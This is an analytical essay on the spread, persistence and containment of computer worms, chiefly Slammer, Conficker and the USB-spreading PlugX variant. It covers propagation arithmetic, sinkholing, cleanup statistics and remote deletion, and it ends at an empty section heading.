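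WannaCry still turns up nine years after the outbreak. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that the company's products protected 71,860 users from ransomware between April and June 2026, and that WannaCry accounted for 7.14 percent of them, or about 5,100 users. Only a generic label covering unnamed ransomware had a larger share. WannaCry's share was almost the same, 7.08 percent, in Kaspersky's report for the third quarter of 2025.

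These percentages count Kaspersky users whose software detected the worm, so they leave out infected machines without such protection, which are the most likely to be spreading it. One neglected computer on an office network could have attacked many of the users counted. Kaspersky also groups all versions of the worm under one name, so its figures don't show how many copies the switch would still stop.

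## Slammer: a worm too fast for human response

Slammer, a worm released on 25 January 2003, infected most of the machines it could reach within about ten minutes, whereas WannaCry had been spreading for hours when Hutchins found its web address. Slammer attacked SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database software, and had no expiry date, stop switch or other built-in limit. It had no payload and only sent out copies of itself, but it sent so many that they overloaded networks around the world and put cash machines and part of an emergency call centre out of action. By the time network operators began to block its traffic, it had almost no machines left to infect.

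### A worm in one packet

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) traces the worm's speed to its size and how it travelled. The program was 376 bytes long, or 404 bytes with the addressing information every message needs, so it fit in a single packet. Code Red was about ten times as large, and Nimda about 150 times.

Code Red spread over TCP, a protocol in which two machines exchange messages to open a connection before any data passes. Each copy of the worm sent an opening message to a random address and waited for an answer, but usually got none. Each copy ran a hundred of these searches at once, but they spent nearly all their time waiting. This delay limited how fast the worm could search, however fast the host's connection was.

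Slammer used UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection or confirming that they arrive. A single packet was enough to exploit the flaw in SQL Server, so the same packet that probed a machine could infect it. Each copy of the worm picked one address after another and sent itself there, as fast as the host's connection allowed.

Each copy of the worm is a packet of 404 bytes, or 3,232 bits, so a link of *C* bits a second can carry at most *C*/3,232 copies a second. That is about 300 for a link of one megabit per second and about 31,000 for one of 100 megabits. The fastest host that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000. Code Red's rate was 11 a second by CAIDA's measurement and six according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues for a talk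 to network operators.

### Doubling every 8.5 seconds

To measure the outbreak, the researchers watched blocks of mostly unused addresses, where almost any packet to the worm's port must have come from the worm. They scaled up what they saw to the whole Internet. The blocks covered only about one in 16,000 addresses. The best record, from the University of Wisconsin, has a gap that begins 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the worm began to spread.

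*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, estimated that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. To grow from one host to 75,000, a worm has to double about 16.2 times (log₂ 75,000), which would take 138 seconds at Slammer's rate and ten hours at Code Red's.

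The 8.5-second doubling time may reflect a calculation error. Moore and colleagues equate it with each infected host infecting seven others a minute, but in the growth equation a β of 7 per minute gives a doubling time of ln 2/β, or 5.9 seconds. Dividing a minute by seven gives 8.6 seconds, but that is the average time one host takes to find its next victim. However, 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts give a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. The true value was probably between six and ten seconds, so the 16.2 doublings would have taken between 96 and 161 seconds.

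The Code Red figure may be too high for the same reason, since six probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable hosts give 23 minutes. None of this changes the main finding that Slammer spread at least roughly a hundred times as fast as Code Red.

A worm as fast as Slammer can also spread through software that few machines run. With 20,000 vulnerable hosts instead of 75,000, Slammer's infections would still have doubled about every 32 seconds. Before Slammer, a flaw in fewer than about 20,000 machines had seemed a poor basis for a scanning worm, because a random probe would rarely hit one.

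### Where the bandwidth ran out

The growth equation, with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, predicts that Slammer would have reached 90 percent of 75,000 hosts in 165 seconds. Moore and colleagues say only that it took less than ten minutes, and they attribute the slower finish to a shortage of bandwidth.

If 75,000 hosts had each kept sending 4,000 probes a second, they would have sent 300 million a second. The measured rate levelled off after about three minutes at a little over 55 million a second, or some 730 per host. Infected machines at the same site shared one connection to the Internet, and once the first few had filled it, further infections there added almost no probes. Some networks failed altogether under the load. According to Weaver and colleagues, the spread matched the equation for about 40 seconds, and links at individual sites filled up in less than a minute. Those 40 seconds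 presumably start when the monitors could first detect the worm, since one infected host would have become only about 26 in that time.

Slammer's only effective limit was the capacity of the networks it was clogging, and that limit took hold too late to protect many hosts. At 55 million probes a second, Slammer probed the average Internet address once every 78 seconds.

The claim that Slammer infected over 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes seems to rest on an estimate from the worm's scanning speed, not on a count of machines. In their first report, Moore and colleagues wrote that at full speed the worm would scan over 90 percent of the Internet in a little more than ten minutes. Completely random probes would have covered that share in three minutes, so the published figure is probably cautious.

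The number of infected hosts is also a minimum. In the first half hour, the monitors recorded 74,856 different addresses, 43 percent of them in the United States and 12 percent in South Korea. In *1434 traffic*, a message to the NANOG mailing list, Weeks (2003) quotes a separate count of about 80,000 by DShield, a project that collects attack reports. Neither count supports eWeek's figure of more than 200,000.

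### The faulty random numbers

Neither count could include every infected machine, because of a mistake in how the worm chose addresses. Slammer used a linear congruential generator, a standard way to make numbers that look random. It multiplies the last number *x* by a constant *a*, adds a constant *b* and keeps the remainder after division by *m*:

x′ = (ax + b) mod m

With well-chosen constants, the generator produces all *m* possible numbers before repeating any. The worm's author meant to use a good set that Microsoft had popularized, but errors in the program made *b* a multiple of four.

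A small example shows why that matters. With *m* = 16, *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, a sequence that starts from 0 visits all 16 numbers. With *b* = 4, a sequence that starts from 0 runs 0, 4, 8, 12 and returns to 0, one that starts from 1 alternates between 1 and 9, and one that starts from 3 stays at 3. The 16 numbers split into eight loops, and a sequence never leaves the loop it starts in.

Slammer's generator split the Internet's addresses in the same way. Two of the 32 bits in the address never changed within any one copy, so each copy could reach at most a quarter of all addresses, and some could reach far fewer.

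This hardly slowed the worm, because each copy took its starting number from the time since its host was last switched on, in thousandths of a second. Different copies therefore landed in different loops, more often in large ones than in small ones. In the example, a random start has a 4 in 16 chance of falling in the loop 0, 4, 8, 12, where each number then comes up a quarter of the time. Each number in that loop therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of coming up at any given step, the same as a number in any other loop. Across thousands of copies, every address was about equally likely to receive a probe. The first version of Code Red had a good random number generator but started it from the same numbers on every host, and it barely spread.

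The mistake hampered the researchers more than it hampered the worm. If a copy's loop contained none of the addresses they were watching, they never saw that copy. They could estimate the worm's total traffic, but they could not count its hosts minute by minute or list every infected machine for cleanup.

### Harm without a payload

Most of the damage began inside the networks that had infected machines. A single infected server could usually send data faster than its site's Internet link could carry it, so a few servers could cut off everyone else there. John Kristoff, a network operator at DePaul University during the outbreak, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected hosts made the university's outside connection essentially unusable. The traffic also crashed routers and switches, including several at Berkeley. Moore and colleagues think the number of packets and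 the number of different destinations exhausted the devices' processors or memory.

The effects reached people who had never used SQL Server. Moore and colleagues list cancelled flights, interference with elections and failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network. eWeek reports that many cash machines and payment terminals in Vancouver stopped working for a couple of hours, and that the worm overloaded several of the root servers that the Internet's domain name system depends on. Threatpost's *The Decline and Fall of Slammer* says that the worm knocked out the Internet in South Korea for a few hours.

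Accounts differ on how badly the worm affected an emergency call centre. In *Information Security*, testimony to Congress for the US General Accounting Office, Dacey (2003) said that the worm had reportedly shut a centre down. Moore and colleagues say only that data-entry terminals failed at the 911 centre in Bellevue, Washington. Their account is safer to rely on because it identifies the place and the equipment.

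The large backbone networks mostly coped. An operator's log in NANOG's *1434 traffic* (2003) records the worm's traffic starting at 05:30:08 UTC and hitting some backbones extremely hard and others only moderately. But Kristoff points out that the backbones with spare capacity kept delivering the worm's packets to smaller networks that could not handle them.

The best-documented case is the infection of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes in *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003). The owner's firewall blocked port 1434, the numbered channel that Slammer used, and would have kept the worm out. But a consultant's company had a connection to the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected that company's server, entered the corporate network through the connection, and spread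 from there to the plant's network.

The plant's computers slowed down during the morning. At 4:50 in the afternoon, about sixteen hours after the outbreak began, the system that displays safety information to the operators went down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer went down at 5:13 for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The worm did not affect the control and protection systems, and according to an NRC (2003) press release, the plant was already shut down. The event burdened the operators, but the commission did not consider it significant.

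### A patch that was six months old

Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002, but the engineers responsible for Davis-Besse's plant computers did not know about it. Dacey told Congress that, according to press reports, the worm had also infected some of Microsoft's own systems.

*Patch and Pray*, an article in the trade magazine CIO, blames the way patches work, because releasing one shows attackers where the flaw is and they can then try to exploit it before everyone has installed the patch. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist quoted there, called disclosure "an attack map". Slammer partly supports his view, since its author borrowed much of the code from a published demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. But the patch also gave owners six months to protect their machines completely, compared with perhaps two minutes once the worm was released.

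Like Code Red, Slammer existed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it. But restarting an unpatched machine did little good if it was still connected, because probes were arriving every minute or so and could reinfect it. The staff at Davis-Besse correctly disconnected their server and installed the patch before putting it back on the network.

Nobody has claimed responsibility for the worm or found the first infected machine, and Moore and colleagues found few clues to its author. The author's aim is therefore unknown, but the worm was runaway at least in the sense that not even its author could control the copies, because their code did nothing but send packets.

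### How fast a filter has to be

No earlier worm had spread as fast as Slammer, but researchers had predicted such speed. Moore and colleagues recall that three of them, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, showed in 2002 that a worm might infect most vulnerable machines in minutes or even seconds, too fast for people to respond. The fastest worms they imagined started with a list of targets. Slammer showed no sign of one and relied on the speed of its probing alone.

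The doubling time sets a deadline for any defence. Suppose a filter takes effect everywhere at once and stops every later probe, so the worm keeps only the hosts it has already infected. The deadlines below assume that the number of infected hosts starts at one and doubles every 8.5 seconds.

| To hold the worm to | Infected hosts | Doublings from one host | The filter must act within |
|---|---|---|---|
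| 0.1% | 75 | 6.2 | 53 seconds |
| 1% | 750 | 9.6 | 81 seconds |
| 10% | 7,500 | 12.9 | 109 seconds |
| 50% | 37,500 | 15.2 | 129 seconds |

A person or machine also has to notice the worm before responding. When 75 hosts were sending 4,000 probes a second each, an unused network of 65,000 addresses would have received four or five a second, enough for a machine to detect. That would have left 28 seconds to stop the worm before it infected more than 1 percent of vulnerable hosts, or 56 seconds before it infected more than 10 percent. Weaver and colleagues give a similar figure in their slides: "We had 30 seconds to 1 minute to do something." No operator could have identified the worm, written a filter and persuaded others worldwide to install it in that time.

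*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 simulation study, found that a content filter had to act within two hours to contain a worm like Code Red. Moore and colleagues also simulated faster worms by raising the probing rate while keeping the same 360,000 vulnerable hosts. At 100 probes a second, a content filter had to act within 18 minutes, and blacklisting the addresses of infected hosts had to take effect within three. At 1,000 probes a second, the content filter had to act within two minutes.

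Slammer's 75,000 hosts, at 4,000 probes a second each, have the same contact rate as 360,000 hosts at about 830. Based on the simulations, a filter would therefore have had a little over two minutes, which is somewhat longer than the table's figure for 1 percent but still too short for a person to respond.

Those deadlines hold only if everyone takes part, and the study found that gaps in coverage matter as much as delay. It modelled the Internet of July 2001 as 11,582 separately run networks and tested filters in only some of them.

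- Against a worm as slow as Code Red, with filters that acted after two hours, the 40 largest Internet providers could hold the outbreak to less than 5 percent of vulnerable hosts. If customers did the filtering instead, at the edges of three-quarters of all networks, the worm still reached over 25 percent.
- Against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not hold it below 18 percent within a day, even if they acted in less than a second.

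The 100 largest providers carried about 99 percent of the paths between vulnerable hosts. A fast worm finds the remaining 1 percent by chance, and each host it infects then probes others. Davis-Besse had the same weakness on a small scale, because one line bypassed a correct filter. Slammer was about eight times as aggressive as the faster of these two simulated worms, so an automatic filter at every large provider would probably have reduced the outbreak without containing it.

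Limiting how fast each machine can send data doesn't depend on people reacting faster than the worm, because the limit is in place before the worm arrives. After Slammer, Kristoff set DePaul's routers to accept no more than 10 megabits a second of outgoing UDP traffic from each 100-megabit connection. This made it harder for an infected machine to fill the university's outside link, and easier to detect the machine, because it hit the limit.

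*Internet Quarantine* discusses a related proposal to limit how often a machine may contact new addresses. If everyone used it, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, but still exponentially. With a tenfold slowdown, Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds and infected 1 percent of vulnerable hosts after about 13 and a half minutes. An automatic system could respond in that time, but people probably could not at midnight on a Friday.

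### What ended the disruption

People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Kristoff recalls that security specialists identified the traffic almost at once and recommended blocking port 1434. Many sites did so within an hour, though Weaver and colleagues date the substantial response to two or three hours after the outbreak. Some large providers disliked filtering because they saw their job as delivering packets, not inspecting them, but many made a temporary exception.

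Conditions for filtering Slammer were close to ideal, because its packets were easy to recognise and little else of importance used its port. If Slammer had attacked web servers, as Code Red did, blocking the port would also have cut off the web. Moore and colleagues think such a filter could have done more harm than the worm.

Filtering traffic and disconnecting infected machines brought the networks back. eWeek reports that much of the traffic had subsided by Saturday evening, though many systems stayed down into Monday. But the response "only stopped side-effects, not Sapphire", as Weaver and colleagues put it. The filters came too late to limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every host it could.

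The side effects also exposed the worm. Moore and colleagues point out that a more careful author could have had the copies stop probing once they had infected everything. If Slammer had stopped probing after ten minutes, identifying the attack might have taken hours or days, and owners might never have found many of the infected machines. As with the Morris worm, a working built-in limit could have helped the author by keeping the worm hidden.

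### Twenty years of leftover packets

Slammer lasted for years, even though restarting a machine removed it, because infected hosts kept finding unpatched machines. At 4,000 probes a second, a single host needs about twelve days to send as many probes as there are Internet addresses. Anyone who connected an unpatched server could therefore expect it to be infected soon, even when few infected hosts were left.

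In *Take Back Wednesday*, Ullrich (2016) reports that Slammer traffic came from 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day in 2003 and 2004. More than seven years after the outbreak, an analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks across the Internet, wrote that Slammer still triggered some of the most frequent alerts on his network and that people had dismissed it as "background radiation". After eight years, Threatpost still ranked it among the leading network attacks.

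At some point the traffic fell sharply. Readers commenting on an article by Shortt, also of the Storm Center, reported that probes of the port had dropped to zero or nearly zero on their networks. One suggested a link to Microsoft's shutdown of a large spam botnet, but noted that the shutdown came a week after the drop. By November 2016, Ullrich counted only about 50 source addresses a day, and he could not tell whether those machines were infected or belonged to researchers.

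In early 2023 Kristoff recorded traffic for several weeks on about 300 systems across the Internet and received no Slammer packets. This was a fairly strong test, because one infected host sending 4,000 random probes a second would hit one of 300 addresses about once an hour, and even a host on a one-megabit link would hit one about every 14 hours. A few copies could survive on private networks, behind filters or in loops that contain none of those addresses, but Kristoff reasonably concluded that the worm was dead for practical purposes.

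Some of the port 1434 filters set up to stop Slammer have outlasted the worm. According to an account APNIC published twenty years after the outbreak, Northwestern University's network still dropped a harmless test message sent from port 1434 but answered the same message when it came from port 1433.

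## Conficker and PlugX: worms that outlived their operators' control

Unlike Slammer, whose copies took no commands, Conficker made each infected machine part of a botnet. The worm appeared in November 2008, and infected machines kept checking for commands for years after its author had stopped sending them. Volunteers cut the author off from most of the botnet by taking over the web addresses the machines checked, but they did not manage to clean the machines, and nearly a million still had the worm in 2014. PlugX, a spying program with a variant that has spread on USB drives since 2020, likewise kept contacting a server after its operators had given up the server's address. The French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7 and found that a single reply could make PlugX delete itself. Authorities in France, the United States and other countries then used this method to remove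 it remotely from thousands of machines.

### How Conficker spread

Conficker used a flaw in a Windows service that accepts requests from other machines, so it could infect a computer without anyone opening a file. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule, because attackers were already using the flaw. The worm appeared four weeks later. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

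*Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history the Rendon Group wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, includes a measurement of the worm's spread on its first night. The research institute SRI was monitoring a block of Internet addresses for probes. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed those addresses, only slightly more than the usual number from older worms. The number began to rise at 6 pm and reached 115,000 an hour by 9 the next morning. That is 5.3 doublings in 15 hours, or one every 2.9 hours. Conficker's own doubling time must have been shorter, because most of the original 3,000 computers were probably infected with older worms.

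A second variant, B, followed on 29 December. It could also copy itself to USB drives and guess weak passwords on shared folders, so it reached machines that the flaw alone would not have exposed. People who saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer often reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in. Several organisations told the Honeynet Project, a volunteer research group, that their machines were reinfected after a restart, and the group wrote a "vaccination" tool to prevent this.

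Conficker was also built to stay on a machine. It turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and blocked access to the websites of companies that could have helped the owner remove it. It used little processor time or bandwidth, so heavy load did not reveal it the way it had revealed the Morris worm and Slammer.

### A new list of web addresses every day

Operators of earlier botnets usually gave their programs a few dozen fixed web addresses to contact for orders, and defenders had become good at blocking those addresses. Each copy of Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 web addresses every day. All copies of a variant calculated the same list, which the author could work out in advance. To reach the machines online that day, the author needed to register only one of the 250 addresses.

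Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could predict the lists too. If they registered an address before the author did, they could point it at a sinkhole. But they had to get every address on every day's list, because the author needed only one to reach the infected machines.

Sinkholes let defenders count the infected machines and keep them waiting for orders, but defenders could not command the botnet, and the worm went on copying itself. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology by a security specialist at ICANN, the body that coordinates web addresses worldwide, explains that infected machines rejected any code without a valid digital signature. Presumably only the worm's author had the key to make one. Conficker's copies ignored unsigned answers and kept running, whereas WannaCry's copies later quit on any answer from their web address, whoever sent it.

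Registering the addresses was also expensive. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had registered addresses before the operators of Srizbi, a spam botnet, could do so. After about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and the operators regained control. By January 2009 a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 Conficker addresses a day, largely at its own expense. ICANN then agreed to waive its fees, which it had never been asked to do before, and most of the registrars involved also stopped charging.

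### From 250 addresses a day to 50,000

On 12 February 2009 Microsoft announced a partnership of companies, researchers and registries, later known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest. By that day the group had registered every web address Conficker would use over the next ten days. Within a week a new variant could receive updates without a web address, and variant C, a major rewrite, was circulating by early March.

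| Variant | Detected | How it reached machines | Where it looked for orders or updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Windows flaw | 250 web addresses a day, with 5 endings such as .com |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Windows flaw, weak passwords, USB drives | 250 web addresses a day, with 8 endings |
| B++ | Mid-February 2009 | As B | As B, plus a route that needed no web address |
| C | Late February or early March 2009 | As an update to earlier variants | 500 of 50,000 web addresses a day, with over 100 endings, and other infected machines |
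| E | 7 April 2009 | As an update to C, and the Windows flaw | Other infected machines |

The names in the table are the Working Group's. Microsoft calls the last three variants C, D and E, which is why some accounts differ on when "Conficker C" appeared.

Variant C was due to generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. Many had country-code endings, so the group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block them. Most cooperated, but some refused to block addresses without a court order, and a few said local rules forbade blocking. The Chinese registry, whose help the group had needed since variant B, had agreed quickly. According to some analysts, it took over addresses that already had owners without checking who they were.

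Some of the generated addresses belonged to real businesses. The list for 13 March included one owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines trying to contact it could have overwhelmed the company's website. The airline redirected the address to one of the group's sinkholes.

The longer list had a cost for the author as well. Each copy of C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses, so it had a 1 percent chance of trying any particular one. If the author got hold of *k* addresses on the same day, the share of machines that tried at least one would be about

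1 − 0.99^*k*

which is 1 percent for one address and does not reach half until *k* is 69. With A or B, one missed address could expose every machine that was online. With C, one missed address a day for a month would expose about a quarter of them. But copies of C could also pass updates directly to one another, so even 1 percent of a million machines might have been enough to start with. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 addresses were mainly a decoy to wear them out, and that the author meant to rely on the direct connections.

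Human error let part of the botnet update before April. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register addresses that machines with the older variants were due to contact, and some of those machines fetched variant C. The Rendon Group counts two missed addresses in one place and three in another. Altogether, nearly a million machines changed to C. "We've lost the battle from a/b to c," one member wrote on 19 March, though most infected machines kept the older variants.

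The press had predicted an attack on 1 April. Nothing happened that day, and the group reported that it had blocked all the addresses. Six days later the author sent variant E to machines infected with variant C through their direct connections to one another, which blocking web addresses could not affect. This supports the members who had called the long list of addresses a decoy.

### The keyboard check and the May deletion date

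Variant A first checked each computer's keyboard setting and did not infect those set to Ukrainian. Analysts suspected that its author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law.

The keyboard check was a poor way to spare Ukraine, because computers there can have Russian or English keyboard settings. The author also abandoned this limit after only 38 days, simply by releasing variant B without it. According to later measurements, infections in Ukraine peaked around February 2009, nearly two years earlier than in most countries. Variant B was already spreading by then, so the early peak does not show how well the check had worked.

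Variant A had another limit, this one unintended. It relied on a file from an outside website to locate machines geographically. When the file moved, the worm could no longer fetch it, and Symantec thought this might have slowed the early spread. Variant B carried its own copy of the file.

Variant E installed a program that sent spam and another that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software, and it was programmed to remove itself on 3 May 2009. Its removal left variant C in place, so the machine stayed in the botnet and could still receive updates. The spam program came from someone else, and researchers suspected that Conficker's author had let a criminal group use the botnet for a month, so the removal date looks like the end of a rental period.

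### What the defenders thought they had achieved

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. Nearly all thought it had succeeded in its main aim of keeping the author from using the botnet for a major attack. Those who considered cleaning the machines an aim called the result an "absolute failure" or a "complete failure", and one thought cleaning them had been impossible from the start.

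The members' claim of success is harder to check than their admission of failure. Variant E showed that the author could still send orders to machines running C. The members also admitted that a determined author would have found another gap in the registrations, and that this one did not seem to have tried very hard. The publicity may have deterred the author, or the author may have had no plan for a major attack. Still, the blocking probably did what the members said for the millions of machines with variants A and B, apart from those that had updated to B++. These machines had no known way to receive orders except through web addresses, and the group knew of no gaps in the registrations after March.

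Registering the addresses took a lot of work, and many of the volunteers had other full-time jobs and did it at night and at weekends. By late March the main mailing list had at least 300 members, some of whom worried that Conficker's author was among them. One member thought that Zeus, a program criminals used to steal money, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

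Conficker was runaway in the sense that its author could no longer control most of the copies, partly because of the defenders. The author could have signed an update that removed the worm, but machines infected with variants A and B would have looked for the update at addresses the group had blocked.

### Addresses are not machines

Nobody could count the machines infected with Conficker directly. The sinkholes recorded the IP address each request came from. As with Code Red, counting these addresses over long periods overstates the number of infected machines, because machines change address. Several machines in an office can also share one address, which lowers the count.

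*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), the most thorough study of Conficker's decline, dealt with this problem. It compared Germany, where a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, with the Netherlands, where a customer could keep the same one for months. Over a week, the cumulative count of German addresses rose much more steeply than the Dutch count, although the daily counts were stable and there can have been few new infections.

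The published figures for Conficker differ by a factor of more than 200, largely because they are counts of different things. The latest figure in the table comes from DomainTools, a company that sells data on web addresses.

| Date | Count | What it is a count of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million | Computers with variant A (estimate by SRI) | The Rendon Group |
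| Peak, undated | 15 million | Computers (estimate by F-Secure, which others thought too high) | The Rendon Group |
| April 2009 | Over 1 million | Internet addresses, variant C | The Rendon Group |
| Late 2009 | About 6 million | Internet addresses, variants A and B | The Rendon Group |
| Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million | Computers behind those 6 million addresses (estimate) | The Rendon Group |
| December 2009 | 300,000 to 400,000 | Internet addresses, variant C | The Rendon Group |
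| All of 2009 | 223 million | Different Internet addresses over the year | Asghari and colleagues |
| All of 2013 | 120 million | Different Internet addresses over the year | Asghari and colleagues |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Machines (estimate) | Asghari and colleagues |
| Six weeks in late 2014 | 12 million | Different Internet addresses over the period | Asghari and colleagues |
| About 2015 | Over 700,000 | Internet addresses "routinely" seen | DomainTools |

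The figures of 12 million addresses and a million machines are counts of nearly the same botnet at nearly the same time. The difference between a million machines and 700,000 addresses may not mean that the botnet shrank, since one figure counts machines and the other counts addresses.

### How the residual population shrank

Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted the different IP addresses seen each hour in 62 countries, because few machines change address within an hour. This count misses machines that are switched off, but the measured rate of decline is still correct if the share of infected machines it misses stays constant. They discarded sudden dips caused by sinkhole failures and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

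They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country:

bots(*t*) = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))) before the peak, at time *t*ₚ

bots(*t*) = *H*e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ)) from the peak on

Before the peak, this is the S-shaped curve of the growth equation, where *K* is the level at which growth would stop, *r* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the time when the count reaches half of *K*. The peak has height *H*, and after it the count falls by a constant proportion γ each week. The researchers also tried standard epidemic models, but these fitted less well in most countries, and the basic one assumes that a cleaned machine is never reinfected. Their own curve describes the data without explaining why machines recover, but it fits closely in all 62 countries.

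Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, more than two years after the patch and nearly two years after the group had begun blocking addresses on a large scale. The worm kept spreading because the sinkholes cut off only its orders, and it probably stopped growing because it ran out of vulnerable machines. At the peak, the hourly count was about 0.1 percent of broadband subscribers in the median country and over 1 percent in the worst.

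The median value of γ was 0.009 per week. Over a year, that is a decline of

1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 37 percent

and the time in which the infected population halves is ln 2/0.009, or 77 weeks. In countries where cleanup was slow, γ was about 0.005, which gives a decline of 23 percent a year and a halving time of 139 weeks. Conficker had doubled in under three hours on its first night.

If a million machines remained infected in September 2014 and the number fell at the median rate, about 4,000 would be left twelve years later. At the slower rate, about 44,000 would be left. The overall decline would probably slow towards that second rate over time, because countries that clean up slowly would account for a growing share of the remaining infections. But twelve years is well beyond the data, and old computers also break or are scrapped.

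Replacement alone does not seem to explain the decline. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it could infect, so people with infected machines were apparently less likely than others to upgrade. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari said such people "might remain infected forever".

### Whether national campaigns helped

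Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres to clean infected computers. The centres collected data from sinkholes and other sources and passed it to Internet providers, who were supposed to warn their customers. The German centre, which opened in 2010, also offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline.

Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how fast it declined. When they compared the rates of decline in countries with and without a centre, they got a p-value of 0.54, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about half the time if the centres made no difference.

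The comparison cannot rule out a small benefit, because only a handful of countries had centres. Staff in Germany also told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker came before its centre opened. Most of the infected machines in these countries were on consumer Internet providers' networks, so the centres had not simply targeted the wrong networks. The German and Dutch campaigns said they had passed on the Conficker data. Providers may have ignored it because the botnet was no longer receiving commands and cleaning up infections costs them money.

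A country's technological development and software piracy rate mattered more. Together they explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infection, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy had a peak 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off updates because they fear an update will disable the software.

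Two North American providers that warned their customers told the researchers that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Both companies had fairly low infection peaks, so the warnings may have helped. The machines were worth cleaning even though nobody was giving Conficker orders, because some also appeared to carry other malware. About 15 percent of the addresses recorded for GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. Address changes may have inflated this overlap, but a day-by-day comparison still found 6 percent.

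### Why nobody cleaned Conficker remotely

The millions of infected machines that contacted the sinkholes every day would have rejected any removal program the group sent them without the signature of the worm's author. Some members thought that a skilled organisation could get around this requirement and take over the botnet, which they mentioned as a danger.

Even with the key, they would have faced a legal problem. Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar led the group for part of its existence. In October 2009 he complained in a Canadian newspaper about the law against running programs on a computer without the owner's permission. He wrote that the law was meant for criminals but had kept scientists and governments from releasing countermeasures, which he compared to vaccines. The group, made up of volunteers from competing companies, also had no authority over other people's computers.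 Piscitello writes that it could offer removal tools but "could not enforce remediation".

### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

PlugX is a program for controlling computers remotely that Chinese state-linked groups have used for spying since about 2008. In 2020 one of these groups, Mustang Panda, added the ability to spread on USB drives. The purpose was to reach networks with no outside connection, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. The variant could also copy files from such a network to a hidden folder on a drive, so that the files could be carried out later.

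The PlugX worm needed a person to start it. It hid a USB drive's contents behind an icon that looked like the drive. Anyone who opened the icon saw their files as expected, while PlugX installed itself on the computer, from which it would infect other drives. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, by Szappanos of the security company Sophos, traces outbreaks of one variant from Papua New Guinea in August 2022 to Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. The worm had spread far beyond any single target.

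Copies of this form contacted one fixed IP address for orders. By September 2023 nothing was answering there, and Sekoia obtained the address from a hosting company for $7. Sekoia expected a few thousand infected machines. Its researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in their conference slides, *Unplugging PlugX*, that between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses made contact each day, and more than 2.5 million did over six months, from over 170 countries. The daily figure is the better guide to the size of the botnet, for the same reason as with Conficker. About 15 countries accounted for more than 80 percent of the infections, with Nigeria, India and Iran at the top.

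Nobody outside the group knows why it gave up the address. After that, its members could no longer direct or stop the copies that depended on the address, and those copies kept infecting drives.

### The delete command

PlugX, unlike Conficker, did not check for a signature, so anyone who held the server's address could send commands to the infected machines. A criminal could have taken the address for $7 as easily as Sekoia did. SecurityWeek reports Sekoia's warning that a new owner could use the machines for "malicious activities".

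The lack of a signature also made removal possible. PlugX had a command that made it delete itself, presumably so that its operators could cover their tracks. This command was a stop switch, but it worked separately on each machine and only when the machine contacted the server for commands. Aimé and Meslay found that one reply from the server was enough to trigger the deletion, and that the same reply worked for every infected machine.

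The command left the worm on any USB drives, so Aimé and Meslay also designed a small cleaning program that the server could send. It would remove PlugX from the computer and from any infected drive plugged in at the time, and move the owner's hidden files back to where they belonged. They called this method very intrusive because it changed the folders on people's drives and deleted the files the worm had collected there.

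Sekoia offered the choice to national police forces and computer emergency teams instead of using either method on its own authority. To take part, a government had to list the networks it was willing to have cleaned, because a machine in one country can connect to the Internet through another. For three months, the server would then answer any PlugX request from those networks with the removal command or the cleaning program.

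### The French and American deletions

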